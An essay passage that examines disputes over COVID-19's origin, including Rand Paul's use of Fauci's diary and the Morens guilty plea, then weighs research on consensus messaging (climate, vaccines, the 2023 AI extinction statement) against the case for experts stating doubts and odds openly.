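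Paul left out Fauci's next sentence, which the Associated Press' *Beyond the Covid origins* (2026) printed with the rest of the passage: "Having said that, somewhere the virus jumped from animals to humans." Fauci had dropped the market explanation for the time being, but he still believed the virus had a natural origin. It could have infected someone on a farm or in a cave, and that person or a later patient could have carried it to the market.

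Paul's inference has some merit, though, because anyone who truly ruled out the market should take a laboratory accident more seriously. Suppose someone puts the chance of a natural origin at the market at 60%, a natural origin elsewhere at 20% and a laboratory accident at 20%. If that person then learns for certain that the market was not the source, the chances of the other two each rise from 20% to 50%.

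But the evidence in January 2020 could not rule out the market as the source. *Paul Distorts Fauci's Diary Entry About COVID-19 and Wet Market* (FactCheck.org, 2026) traces that evidence. Two days before Fauci's entry, *The Lancet* had published a study of the first 41 hospital patients with confirmed infections. About a third of them, including the one who fell ill first, had no known connection to the market. *Science* reported this on the day of the entry, under a headline that the market "may not" be the source. In his diary, Fauci overconfidently turned this into "now we know". In 2021 scientists reported that the first recognised patient did have a link to the market after all. Paul's case depends on Fauci having "known" something that later evidence counted against.

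The accusation that Fauci kept his view from the public is wrong. On 27 January, the day after the diary entry, he suggested on Fox News that the market might not be the original source. On 17 February he told *USA Today*, in nearly the same words as the entry, that epidemiologists thought the market was "an amplifier of something that was already going on", and that the virus "didn't necessarily start in the market".

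At the hearing, Paul played nine video clips of Fauci talking about markets. The earliest is from 3 April 2020, more than two months after the diary entry. By then "Proximal Origin" had been published, and Fauci has indicated that the paper persuaded him. In at least four of the clips, Fauci said the origin was uncertain. In another, he was talking about the coronavirus outbreak that began in 2002.

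Paul also quoted Fauci's notes on the conference call of 1 February 2020. He wrote that only two of the twelve scientists had concluded that the virus was natural and "the rest felt that deliberate insertion was possible", so it "was never a 50/50 room". FactCheck.org objects that in a later entry Fauci described the split as roughly half and half. That entry dates from June 2021, sixteen months after the call, and I would normally trust the note from the day of the call over it.

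 Paul's mistake lies in his reading of "possible". Ten scientists who think something is possible, and worth investigating, may each still think it unlikely.

For part of 2021, Fauci was more certain of a natural origin in private than in public, which is the opposite of the difference Paul alleges. In July he wrote in the diary that a natural origin was "almost certain", and a month later that there was "no question in my mind" about it. That November he told CBS viewers that "we don't know how and where it originated".

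The selective quotation is exploitation, because Fauci's doubt about one market does not support the conclusion that he lied about a natural origin. FactCheck.org belongs to Jamieson's centre, so the two are not independent critics, but anyone can check the dates and the sentence missing from the quotation. FactCheck.org's own account is also slightly oversimplified. It says that within days the scientists on the call had concluded that engineering was extremely unlikely, but Andersen was still writing in mid-April 2020 that he could not fully rule it out.

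In the same *USA Today* interview, Fauci called an accidental or deliberate release "extremely unlikely". Three days later, Andersen told *Nature* that the data did not allow him to dismiss a laboratory origin. Paul would have done better to ask how much Fauci knew about those doubts, which was a reasonable question.

### Treating an open question as a cover-up

The White House page includes five arguments for a laboratory origin. Most of them begin with a real doubt.

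| White House argument | The doubt behind it | Where it goes too far |
|---|---|---|
| The virus has a feature not found in nature | Its closest known relatives lack a furin cleavage site | Many other coronaviruses have evolved one naturally |
| All cases stem from a single introduction into humans | Scientists cannot observe the first infections directly | Analyses of viral sequences point to two, and a natural virus needs only one |
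| Wuhan's leading SARS laboratory did risky work with inadequate safeguards | Andersen privately thought some of the safeguards too lax | Nobody has shown that the laboratory had the virus |
| Its researchers fell ill in autumn 2019 with COVID-like symptoms | An early infection there would be important evidence | FactCheck.org finds the claims too vague and shifting to be informative |
| Evidence of a natural origin would have surfaced by now | Nobody has found an infected animal | The market's live mammals were gone before testing began |

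The third argument is the strongest, and it justifies demanding the laboratory's records. The fifth treats an open question as proof of guilt. It would be valid only after a thorough search, and the same reasoning would count equally against a laboratory origin. China's government controls access to the evidence for both a natural and a laboratory origin.

Paul and his colleagues drew a similar conclusion from Fauci's silence. At the hearing on 29 July 2026, Fauci declined to answer more than 100 times, citing his Fifth Amendment right against self-incrimination. On 6 August the committee voted 8–7 along party lines to hold him in contempt of Congress (Greene, 2026, *A Senate Panel Has Voted to Hold Fauci in Contempt of Congress*).

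Paul argued that Fauci had nothing to fear, because President Biden had pardoned him for any federal offences between 1 January 2014 and 19 January 2025. But the pardon did not cover what he might say at the hearing, and Republicans had themselves pointed out that false statements there could lead to perjury charges. Even an innocent man facing a hostile questioner might well stay silent on the advice of a careful lawyer. Barbara McQuade, a former federal prosecutor, told Greene that Fauci would have a "bulletproof" defence, but Jonathan Shaub, a law professor who has also served in Democratic administrations, thought the effect of a pardon on the right to silence was unsettled.

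The vote may have little legal effect. A contempt resolution normally needs the approval of the full Senate, where Republicans were unlikely to get the 60 votes needed to end a filibuster. Paul said he would take the resolution straight to the Justice Department, while Roll Call's *Fauci could face criminal contempt charge following panel vote* (2026) describes it as going to the Senate's president for certification. On 14 August Fauci declined to appear voluntarily before a second Senate panel. His silence leaves fair questions unanswered, including what he knew when he cited "Proximal Origin" in public.

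House Republicans investigated David Morens's emails and accused him of concealing records before prosecutors charged him, and his guilty plea shows they were right about the concealment. Morens was a senior adviser at Fauci's institute from 2006 to 2022. On 18 August 2026 he pleaded guilty to conspiring to defraud the United States, which carries a maximum sentence of five years. The Justice Department alleged that he had used a private email account to get around public records laws, according to ABC News' *Ex-Fauci adviser pleads guilty to plotting to conceal COVID-19 research records* (2026). He had earlier denied to Congress that he was trying to evade those laws. His sentencing is set for 12 November.

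HHS OIG's *Former Senior NIAID Official Pleads Guilty* (2026), a notice from the health department's inspector general, describes what the official hid as "communications about coronavirus research grants", including some about an effort to revive a controversial grant. ABC News refers to records "related to research on the origins" of the pandemic, which could be misread to mean that he had buried findings about where the virus came from. Prosecutors did not charge Fauci in the case.

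The plea is a good reason to distrust the institute's past answers to records requests and to look for missing records. It also shows, along with Andrew Rambaut's advice to his co-authors to "stay off email", that it was not paranoid to be suspicious of how these people handled records. But the plea is much weaker evidence about the virus's origin, because officials hide emails to protect a grant or a colleague, or to avoid embarrassment, and they would have had those motives whether the virus came from a laboratory or a raccoon dog.

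### Sliding from an accident to a weapon

The claim that someone released a weapon requires that the virus came from a laboratory and that someone altered it, meant it as a weapon and released it on purpose. If we very generously give a laboratory origin a 50% chance, and each later step a 50% chance given the steps before it, the whole story has about a 6% chance of being true. People who go straight from a laboratory origin to a released weapon don't multiply these probabilities, usually because they use the same word for two different steps.

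The word "deliberate" is easy to misread. When Fauci noted that scientists thought "deliberate insertion" was possible, he meant that someone might have put a piece of genetic code into the virus on purpose, as researchers do in ordinary experiments. A reader who sees the phrase in a post on X could take it to mean a deliberate attack, even though a virus modified on purpose in an experiment could escape by accident.

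The White House's vocabulary has a similar effect. Gain-of-function research can make a pathogen more potent or more transmissible. The White House describes it as "gene altering and organism supercharging". That sounds more like an arms programme than a laboratory method, although the White House does not allege a weapon in any of its five arguments.

Other people did claim that the virus was a Chinese weapon, and they did not need the virologists' doubts to do so. By 2021, according to *Critical Rationalism and Trust in Science*, these stories had grown to include claims that someone had imported the virus to control populations and that political elites were using lockdowns to keep people poor. American intelligence agencies unanimously reject the weapon claim. Using a quote from an expert who thinks an accident is possible to support that claim is the clearest case of exploitation in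 the dispute.

### Reading a weak judgement as a verdict

In 2024 Paul told a Senate hearing that nobody knew for certain whether the virus came from a laboratory, but that there was "a preponderance of evidence indicating that it may have". In American law, a preponderance of evidence makes a claim more likely than not, whereas "may have" means only that it is possible. Listeners could understand him to mean either, and if a critic challenged one claim, Paul could defend the other.

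In January 2025 the CIA judged, with low confidence, that a laboratory origin was more likely, but a White House page that appeared later that year is subtitled "The True Origins of Covid-19", which leaves no room for doubt. Supporters of a laboratory origin often add the FBI and the Department of Energy to the CIA and count three agencies on their side. FactCheck.org notes that the three do not agree on which laboratory was responsible, so they have not endorsed the same account of what happened.

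Supporters of a natural origin overstate their case too. Gigi Gronvall of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security told FactCheck.org that there was "overwhelming scientific evidence" for an origin at the Wuhan market. WHO's advisory group, which also favoured a natural origin, found the available data inconclusive. Gronvall may be weighing the same evidence differently, but people who hear only that the evidence is "overwhelming" will not expect other experts to be unsure.

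Paul has also tried to explain away the agencies' doubts. On 11 June 2026 he published nearly 90 pages of emails and other documents about Fauci's contacts with national security officials. The Washington Examiner's *Rand Paul targets Fauci links to national security in COVID origins* (2026) reported that they show how Fauci steered those officials away from the idea of a laboratory accident. If he did, the agencies' judgements were less independent than they appeared. But it is normal for officials to consult the government's best-known infectious disease expert during a pandemic. To show that Fauci steered them, Paul would need to show that an agency changed its judgement because of what Fauci told it. The agencies went on to disagree with one another, and three of them favour a laboratory accident as the explanation.

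### What the public came to believe

Many Americans suspected a laboratory while the virologists' doubts were still private, so those doubts cannot explain the suspicion. The Pew Research Center surveyed Americans from 10 to 16 March 2020, finishing the day before *Nature Medicine* published "Proximal Origin". It found that 43% thought the virus had arisen naturally, 23% thought someone had developed it intentionally in a laboratory, and only 6% thought a laboratory had made it by accident.

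In early 2023 about two-thirds of Americans told the polling firm YouGov that the virus had definitely or probably come from a laboratory in China. This poll is not directly comparable with Pew's, which did not offer the escape of an unaltered virus as an answer. Still, most Americans already believed in a laboratory origin months before the House released the Slack messages in July 2023, so the messages did not create that belief, although they gave believers better quotations to support it.

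*Framing the Origins of COVID-19*, an experiment from the first year of the pandemic, found that messages presenting one origin or another strongly affected what people believed. It also found that people who thought the Chinese government might have created the virus were more willing to penalise China, while those who thought it was natural were more supportive of extra money for biomedical research. So a shift from believing in an accident to believing in a weapon can affect policy even if no one ever proves where the virus came from.

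Americans' trust in scientists fell over the same years, though most still trust them. In April 2020, Pew found that 87% had at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists to act in the public's interest. The figure was 77% in December 2021, 73% in October 2023 and 76% in October 2024. Nearly all of the decline was among Republicans, who went from 85% to 66%, while Democrats went from 91% to 88%.

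The origins dispute probably accounts for only a small part of this fall in trust. About ten of the fourteen points were lost by December 2021, while Americans were fighting over masks, school closures and vaccine mandates, and a year and a half before the Slack messages became public. Trust then recovered slightly in the year after their release. The dispute may still have contributed to the early fall, because the argument over a laboratory leak had revived in mid-2021, when journalists obtained some of Fauci's emails. The partisan split does not help to separate the causes, since Republicans were also more hostile to mandates and closures. The surveys predate the diary, the contempt vote and Morens's guilty plea, so they cannot show how the 2026 disclosures affected trust.

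## The case for leading with what experts agree on

People who want experts to lead with what they agree on would still let them express doubts, but ask them to keep those doubts in proportion. They argue that anyone can easily manufacture doubt, that lay readers give minority opinions too much weight, and that governments delay acting while experts look divided.

### Manufactured doubt

In 1969 an executive at the tobacco company Brown & Williamson wrote a memo containing the line "Doubt is our product". Pomona College Magazine's *Fire & Water* (2019) recounts that the memo called doubt the best way to compete with the facts already in the public's mind. The industry only had to persuade smokers and politicians that scientists were still arguing about whether cigarettes were safe.

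In *Merchants of Doubt*, the historians Oreskes and Conway (2011) trace this tactic through four decades. They describe a small group of scientists, with close ties to industry and politics, who cast doubt on the evidence that smoking causes lung cancer, that coal smoke causes acid rain and that CFCs damage the ozone layer. The same people later said that the science of global warming was "not settled". An honest scientist might doubt any one of these findings, but when the same few people doubt all four, and all four are arguments for regulation, they are probably objecting to the regulation.

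Acid rain shows how doubt can delay a law. Researchers understood the problem by 1981, according to LitCharts' *Certainty, Doubt, and the Scientific Method*, a study guide to the book. But two of the contrarian physicists, William Nierenberg and Fred Singer, contributed to a 1984 official report arguing that the research did not yet justify government action. The proposed regulations failed, and the United States had no comparable law until 1990. The report gave the government a scientific-sounding reason to wait, but a government that disliked regulation might have waited anyway, so we can't blame the report for all six years.

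Some uncertainty always remains, so people can always use this tactic. Experts who dwell on the gaps in their knowledge may supply its users with quotations.

A false statement about how far experts agree can also mislead people, at least for a while. Tschötschel's *What is the Impact of Consensus Messages in Germany?* describes a 2026 experiment on 943 Germans, some of whom were falsely told that only 55% of climate scientists agree that humans are changing the climate. This lowered their estimates of the agreement, but the estimates recovered when they saw the correct figure soon afterwards. People who saw the correct figure before an educational video also learned more from it.

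### Minority opinions

Readers can misjudge a minority of experts even when they know exactly how small it is. Koehler (2016) tested this in *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?* by giving people a full count of the experts on each side of a question and also showing some of them a comment from each side.

Pacific Standard's *Consensus Is No Match for False Balance* describes a version with 393 participants and a panel of economists. The economists largely agreed about carbon taxes and surge pricing for taxis but split fairly evenly over how information technology and a minimum wage affect jobs. Participants who also read the opposing comments were about a third less likely to believe the economists had reached a consensus. This suggests that a journalist who quotes both sides can't fix the imbalance by printing the numbers.

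People also underestimate agreement when nobody gives them the numbers. *Communicating doctors' consensus persistently increases COVID-19 vaccinations* (Bartoš, Bauer and colleagues, 2022) reports a February 2021 survey of 9,650 Czech doctors, 89% of whom trusted the approved vaccines. When members of the public guessed this figure, their most common answer was 50%. The researchers suspect that journalists caused this underestimate by pairing a doctor who favoured the vaccines with one who did not, but they could not test that.

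In July 2025 Edward Holmes, Andrew Rambaut, Kristian Andersen and Robert Garry made the same complaint about coverage of the pandemic's origin. In an article that the University of Sydney republished, they argued that commentators who gave equal weight to a laboratory leak and a natural origin had "added fuel to the conspiracy fire". They cited the WHO advisory group's report and set out evidence that the virus first spread in the district around the Wuhan market, including early hospital admissions, excess pneumonia deaths and infections among health workers.

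They also blamed false balance for helping to justify cuts to American health agencies and the country's withdrawal from WHO, and for drawing attention away from the wildlife trade, which could start another pandemic. They did not show how much the origins dispute contributed to the cuts.

These four wrote "Proximal Origin", so they are parties to the dispute, and in their article they defend the paper and deny that officials pressured them. This doesn't make them wrong about false balance, but their article overstates the agreement. They write that earlier reports had reached "similar conclusions" to the advisory group's, that the pandemic probably began at the market and "was not the result of a lab leak". But the advisory group had not ruled out an accident.

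The virologist James Alwine and 40 co-authors made a similar case more carefully in the *Journal of Virology*. They complained that news reports often left out the stronger evidence for a natural origin, and they cited a survey in which 38% of 510 researchers who had published on COVID-19 reported harassment. But they also wrote, "We cannot currently disprove the lab leak hypothesis", according to Science-Based Medicine, a blog that strongly supports their argument. Readers learn which origin the authors think is likelier and that the question is still open.

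### What consensus messages change

Researchers have tested this approach most often on climate change, where at least 97% of the peer-reviewed literature supports the conclusion that human activity is the cause. The widest test, *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (Većkalov et al., 2024), randomly assigned 10,527 people recruited online to read one of three messages. The first said that 97% of climate scientists agree that human-caused climate change is happening. The second added that 88% agree it is a crisis. The control group read that 97% of dentists recommend brushing your teeth twice a day.

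The table shows the effect of the first message. Cohen's d is the difference between two groups' average scores, divided by how widely individual scores vary. The last column converts d into the share of people in the message group who would score above the control group's average if scores followed a bell curve. A message with no effect would give 50%.

| Outcome | Cohen's d | Share above the control average |
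|---|---|---|
| Estimate of how many climate scientists agree | 0.47 | 68% |
| Belief that humans cause climate change | 0.10 | 54% |
| Belief that climate change is happening | 0.06 | 52% |
| Worry about climate change | 0.05 | 52% |
| Support for society doing more | 0.02 | 51% |

The message substantially corrected people's idea of what scientists think, changed their own beliefs much less, and had almost no effect on what they wanted society to do. The last result was weak evidence against any direct effect on support. Participants were unusually well educated and had already guessed, on average, that 85% of climate scientists agreed, so their estimates needed less correction than other people's might.

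In earlier experiments, messages about scientific consensus also affected people's perception of expert agreement more than their own beliefs. *Scientific-Consensus Communication About Contested Science*, a meta-analysis of 43 experiments on climate change, genetically modified food and vaccines, found effect sizes of 0.55 for perceived agreement and 0.12 for belief, on a measure very similar to Cohen's d.

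Researchers dispute whether these messages increase support for policy. The main theory, the gateway belief model, holds that learning about a consensus strengthens people's beliefs and worries, which then make them more willing to support action. Van der Linden, Leiserowitz and colleagues (2015), in *The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change as a Gateway Belief*, supported it with an experiment on 1,104 Americans. Kahan (2017), in *The "Gateway Belief" illusion*, reanalysed their data and found no significant difference in belief or policy support between people who saw the message and the control group. Van der Linden, Leiserowitz and Maibach, in *Gateway illusion or cultural cognition confusion?*, replied that the message changed key beliefs directly and support for action indirectly, as their model predicts.

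An indirect effect is hard to prove, even when the data are consistent with one. The experimenters randomly assigned who saw the message, so they can be confident that it changed people's estimates of agreement. They did not randomly assign how worried people became. People who worry more also tend to support action more, but a third trait, such as general concern for the environment, could cause both.

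*A meta-analytic structural equation analysis of the Gateway Belief Model* (2025) pooled nine studies with 12,975 participants and found an increase in support for public action. But seven of the nine studies came from the United States, and Tschötschel reports almost no effect in Germany, where most people already accept the science and support climate measures. The 27-country result is also compatible with a very small positive effect. These results suggest that a single consensus message may raise support for policy slightly in some countries.

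*A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages* (Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2026) tested ten well-known strategies on 13,544 Americans. Six shifted several attitudes by 1 to 4 percentage points, and none increased donations to environmental causes. *How to Talk About Climate Change Across Political Divides* (Reinhart and Pobis, 2026) reports that consensus messages had the largest effect on the belief that the world has warmed. ScienceUpFirst's *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages* reports that the most successful message combined the consensus with a warning about fake debates. This finding fits the argument from manufactured doubt.

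Some critics fear that consensus messages annoy conservatives and harden their views. Rode, Dent and Ditto (2022), in *Climate Change Consensus Messages May Cause Reactance in Conservatives*, tested this concern using 20 American experiments with 19,200 participants. The average effect on climate attitudes was 0.09, with 0.11 for liberals and 0.06 for conservatives. That difference could be due to chance, and they found no evidence that the messages backfired. A different megastudy, described in Anthropocene's *The first megastudy of climate messages hints at what motivates different audiences* (2024), found that a consensus message raised support for climate policy by 9% in Romania but lowered it by 5% in Canada. Some of that contrast may be noise, since Većkalov and colleagues found no sign that the effect on support differed between countries.

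The best evidence that a consensus message can change behaviour comes from the Czech vaccine study. In March 2021 Bartoš and colleagues showed the results of their doctors' survey to a random half of 2,101 people. Two weeks later, that half's average estimate of the share of doctors who trusted the vaccines was 5 percentage points higher than the control group's. From July, when every adult could get a vaccine, the people shown the survey were about 4 percentage points more likely than the control group to have had one, and the gap lasted until the study ended in November. The message reduced the number of unvaccinated people by 13% to 16%.

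Four points is a large effect for a few charts that people saw once. Expert agreement is probably more persuasive for a vaccine than for a climate law. Learning that nine in ten doctors trust a vaccine gives someone most of what they need to decide whether to take it, but people who learn that climate scientists agree still have to form a view on taxes, jobs and what other countries will do.

### The 2023 statement on AI

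On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, applied this approach to AI in a one-sentence statement. It said that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside other dangers to whole societies such as pandemics and nuclear war. *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023) reported that more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed it. They included the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The organisers' post, *Statement on AI Extinction*, noted that no executives from Meta had signed.

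The organisers wrote in a preamble that people found it hard to voice concerns about the most severe risks and that a short statement might help, according to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023). TechYes reported that they kept it to 22 words so that as many people as possible could accept it.

To get that agreement, they left out how likely extinction is, when it might happen, what would cause it and what to do about it. *Read This Terrifying One-Sentence Statement About AI's Threat to Humanity* (Bova, 2023) reports that Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, listed several routes to disaster in an email to a news outlet, including the use of AI to make bioweapons, but none of them is in the statement. Someone with a p(doom) of 1% and someone with a p(doom) of 50% could both sign it without misrepresenting their views.

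The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* was less careful than the statement itself. Its headline put the risk of extinction from AI "on Scale with Nuclear War", but the signers had agreed that the two risks deserve similar priority, not that they are similar in size.

A list of signatures is also weaker evidence of consensus than the climate or vaccine figures. Bartoš and colleagues knew how many doctors they had asked, so they could report a percentage. The 350 signatures show that some of the most eminent people in the field thought the risk was serious, but not what share of the field agreed.

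*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, compares AI with climate change, arguing that scepticism about climate science delayed policy and that scepticism about AI safety could be catastrophic. The comparison works only if the sceptics about AI safety are wrong, and AI researchers have nothing like climate scientists' 97% agreement to show that they are.

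Consensus messages can also promote AI, so an AI company could use them as easily as a safety group could. *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) reports two experiments in which they increased support for beneficial uses of the technology.

### When experts don't agree

The main objection is that this approach only works when experts have reached a consensus. When they haven't, a communicator who wants to lead with agreement will be tempted to exaggerate it, as "Proximal Origin" did by rejecting every laboratory scenario.

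Exaggerating agreement may do lasting harm, because people also judge scientists by the agreement they report. *Learning from and about scientists*, a survey experiment on 2,545 people, found that up to about 40% of a consensus message's effect on climate beliefs came through how credible, and especially how skilled, the scientists seemed. The experiment did not test what happens when the public later learns that scientists overstated their agreement, but it is reasonable to worry that those scientists could lose credibility and find it harder to persuade people of a real consensus.

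Honestly reporting a partial consensus may not persuade many people. In the 27-country study, adding that 88% of climate scientists call climate change a crisis did not further increase belief, worry or support. One possible reason is that participants had already guessed the figure was about 84%. Another is that 88% leaves enough dissenters to weaken the message. An accurate message about the origin of COVID-19 would have included even more dissent, since about a fifth of the specialists surveyed in 2024 thought an accident more likely than a natural origin.

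Defenders of the approach can reply that experts often agree that a risk deserves action while disagreeing about its size. In the town whose engineers are split between a 1% and a 9% chance that the dam will fail, if a failure would cost $1 billion and $5 million of repairs would prevent it, the expected loss is $10 million by the first group's estimate and $90 million by the second's. Both figures exceed the cost of the repairs, so all ten engineers should recommend them, and they can do so together while still reporting their disagreement about the odds.

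Virologists could have done something similar in 2020 without declaring a laboratory accident implausible. Whatever they thought about the origin, they could have agreed that live wildlife markets and risky virus research both needed tighter controls. Holmes privately reached half of this conclusion in his May 2020 messages about the Global Virome Project.

People who are not experts can also agree on priorities without agreeing on a number. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience of a talk at Harvard about the existential risk from AI. Afterwards, 96% of respondents agreed that the risk should be a global priority, and their median estimate of its probability, if development continued unimpeded, was 70%. But people who choose to attend such a talk are not typical, and the case for action is easier to make to people who think the risk is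 70% than to people who think it is 1%.

The agreement also covers only measures modest enough for the least worried experts to support. If the town could prevent the flood only by building a new dam for $50 million, the engineers who put the risk at 9% should still say yes, but those who put it at 1% should say no. Similarly, an AI researcher who puts the risk of extinction at 1% might support outside safety tests but oppose a long halt in development that a colleague who puts it at 50% thinks obviously necessary. Both could have signed the 2023 statement, but a government considering a halt would need to know how many signers were closer to 1% and how many to 50%.

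## The case for stating doubts and odds openly

People who favour openness would give that government every signer's estimate, even if the spread made their agreement look weak. They argue that a government deciding on a halt, or a parent deciding on a vaccine, has to live with the result, so experts should not steer the decision by leaving out doubts that might change it. This moral argument would hold even if nobody learned what the experts had left out. The practical argument is that people often do find out, and the experts then lose more trust than they would have lost by being candid.

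### Trust and trustworthiness

Trustworthiness is the honesty, competence and reliability that would justify listeners' trust. In *Which comes first*, an essay for the BBC, the philosopher Onora O'Neill calls it perverse to treat trust as more basic than trustworthiness. In a talk, *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, she mentions the people who trusted too much and handed their savings to the fraudster Bernard Madoff. She would rather see trust "intelligently placed and intelligently refused" than more of it.

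On O'Neill's view, an expert who hides a doubt and keeps the public's confidence has not succeeded, because people now trust someone who is misleading them. So even if "Proximal Origin" kept confidence in virologists high, that would not justify it by her standard.

She does not think that publishing everything is enough, either. Many people won't find the information, won't understand it, or can't tell whether to believe it. Experts also have to let outsiders check their honesty and competence. Kristian Andersen posted "70/30" under a bat emoji and gave no reasons, so it would have failed this standard even if a newspaper had printed it on its front page.

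Michael Blastland, David Spiegelhalter and three colleagues turned similar ideas into practical advice in "Five rules for evidence communication", which *Nature* published in November 2020. *Be clear, be trustworthy* (Freiberger and Thomas, 2023) lists the rules: inform rather than persuade, offer balance but not false balance, disclose uncertainties, state the quality of the evidence, and inoculate people against misinformation by warning them about misleading claims before they encounter them. *Key principles for better evidence communication* (The Publication Plan, 2021) explains the reasoning behind the first rule. Researchers have traditionally been told to "sell the science", but omitting important information to do so may damage trust in the research.

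If Andersen had followed these rules in June 2020, he might have written that he thought a natural origin was about 70% likely and that the evidence was poor. He might have added that he could not rule out that someone had inserted the furin cleavage site, though he had no evidence that anyone had, and that none of this suggested a weapon. This would have taken about four sentences, and most of it was already in his messages.

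The rules are closer to the case for leading with agreement than they may seem. Sander van der Linden, one of their five authors, also helped develop the gateway belief model behind many consensus messages. An expert who reports that 97% of climate scientists agree is informing people, if that figure is right. Presenting the 3% minority as half the field would also break the rule against false balance.

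Spiegelhalter, Freeman and colleagues (2020) wrote in *The Guardian* that people had continued to trust scientists since Britain's first lockdown, despite the scientists' open disagreements and changes in official advice. This is encouraging, but people might have trusted scientists even more if the scientists had agreed.

### What false certainty cost

Jane Qiu argues that scientists harmed themselves by shutting down legitimate inquiry into the origin of COVID-19. She disagrees with *Blame*, a documentary she appeared in, which holds that right-wing media made people distrust science by spreading lab leak theories. Qiu thinks the distrust came first. In 2011 two research teams announced that they had made more transmissible versions of the H5N1 bird flu virus, and the outcry led to a pause in American funding for such work. Many people stayed uneasy because they thought virologists and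 their funders had not taken their worries seriously. Some of them already distrusted virologists when virologists dismissed the possibility of a laboratory accident in 2020.

An exaggerated consensus can last longer than it should because it discourages the experts who could correct it. Qiu writes that scientists who published evidence for a natural origin in 2022 declared the case closed. Vincent Munster, a virus ecologist who leans towards a natural origin, told her that some of his colleagues defend their theories "like a religion". Filippa Lentzos, a left-leaning biosafety expert in London, found it hard to discuss the possibility of a laboratory accident openly because she risked appearing to side with the right.

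Qiu's chronology is sound, but it doesn't show how much the earlier distrust mattered. Pew found that Americans' confidence in scientists was still high in April 2020, which is hard to reconcile with her description of distrust as "deeply entrenched". But people can trust scientists in general and still worry about the few who alter viruses, and Pew did not ask about that group.

Pielke thinks the 2026 messages show a cover-up of doubt, but accepts that none of them proves a laboratory origin. His most serious charge concerns an investigation that never took place. In *Proximal Origins, Scientific Integrity, and "Shadow" Science Advice*, Pielke (2024) points out that the White House science office asked the National Academies about the virus's origin on 3 February 2020, and that three days later the Academies offered to assemble a committee of experts. Jeremy Farrar, who had organised the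 conference call, also wanted a respected international body to examine the question "with a completely open mind".

Within a week, Farrar described the virologists' draft as a way to "lay down a respected statement to frame whatever debate goes on". Anthony Fauci and Francis Collins later cited the published paper as authoritative. Pielke concludes that the paper took the place of a formal inquiry.

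The sequence of events fits his account but does not prove it. Officials in the first weeks of a pandemic had other reasons to put off an inquiry, and a committee in Washington would still have needed records from Wuhan. But officials who believe scientists have already answered a question have little reason to fund a committee to investigate it.

Pielke also describes how Andersen and his co-authors treated outsiders who shared their doubts. On 22 May 2020 a BBC correspondent forwarded a critique from an unnamed molecular biologist, who thought the furin cleavage site looked like a deliberate insertion and asked whether investigators should examine the Wuhan institute's records. Andersen mocked the critic in private and decided not to answer. Less than three weeks later, he told his co-authors that he could not rule out an insertion himself. If he had said so publicly, people would have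 found it harder to treat the biologist as a crank.

### A simple model of concealment

The practical argument for candour depends on how likely hidden doubts are to be discovered. A simple algebraic model with invented numbers illustrates this.

Suppose an expert has a doubt and can either admit it or hide it. Count her trust from the level she would have if she admitted it. If she hides the doubt and nobody finds out, she gains an amount g. If somebody exposes her, she loses an amount L. When the chance of exposure is p, hiding the doubt changes her trust on average by

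(1 − p) × g − p × L

This is above zero only if p is less than g/(g + L). If L is five times g, the limit is one in six. If L equals g, the expected gain from hiding the doubt is positive whenever exposure is less likely than not.

There is some reason to think L is larger than g. The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci, in *Covid a lesson for officials on fragility of trust*, cites the saying that trust is "built in drops and lost in buckets", though the saying is no evidence of whether L is two or twenty times g. The size of g is also unknown. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues examined in five experiments whether admitting a doubt reduces trust. If it doesn't reduce trust at all, g is zero and concealing the doubt is never worthwhile.

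Exposure also becomes more likely with time. If the chance is 5% a year, the cumulative chance is about 14% after three years and 19% after four. An expert who would break even at a one-in-six chance of exposure is ahead for three years and behind from the fourth, and most scientific careers last much longer than four years.

Andersen's doubts began to surface after about fifteen months. In June 2021, a note in which he had wondered whether someone had engineered the virus came to light among Fauci's released emails (Zimmer and Gorman, 2021). House subpoenas produced the Slack messages two years later. Even deliberate efforts to avoid leaving records failed. Tufekci later quoted an email in which Fauci's adviser David Morens assured a correspondent that "we're all smart enough to know to never have smoking guns".

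These cases probably make exposure look more likely than it is, because nobody can count the doubts that experts hid successfully. American officials, and scientists who write to them, are also unusually vulnerable to records requests and subpoenas.

The model leaves out any harm beyond lost trust. In March 2020 officials claimed that masks were harmful, and Tufekci suspected them of trying to avoid panic over a shortage. If frank advice had left nurses without masks, some might have fallen ill, and the formula omits that harm. False certainty can also do physical harm. Tufekci blames needlessly closed parks and delays in reopening schools on the authorities' slowness to accept that the virus was airborne.

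The case for hiding doubts also leaves out the harm to other experts. An expert who hides a doubt keeps all of the gain if it stays hidden, but if it comes out, people also lose trust in colleagues who hid nothing. Hiding a doubt can therefore be worth the risk for one virologist even when it isn't for the field as a whole.

### If the virologists had published their odds

Suppose a short follow-up to "Proximal Origin", published in the same journal in June 2020, had given odds of 70 to 30 against a laboratory origin. Those odds are more realistic for June than for March, when Andersen was surer of a natural origin.

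Stating doubts and odds openly might have done a lot of good and caused little fuss. David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, came close to testing this in November 2020, when he published an article arguing that scientists had very little hard data and that both hypotheses remained viable. According to Stanford Magazine's *Germ Theories* (2021), the article drew far less attention than the letter he and 17 other scientists published in *Science* the following May. So perhaps few people would have made a scandal of Andersen's odds if he had made them public.

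The May 2021 letter also got results. Relman said that Democrats in Congress, who had largely shunned the idea of a laboratory origin, began to take it seriously. President Biden ordered a new intelligence investigation the same month. The signatories didn't have to favour a laboratory origin to support an investigation. KFF Health News' *To the Bat Cave* reports that Ralph Baric signed even though he believed the virus was natural. If Kristian Andersen and his "Proximal Origin" co-authors had published their odds in June 2020, they might have prompted a similar investigation almost a year earlier, and Senator Rand Paul would have had much less to release in 2026.

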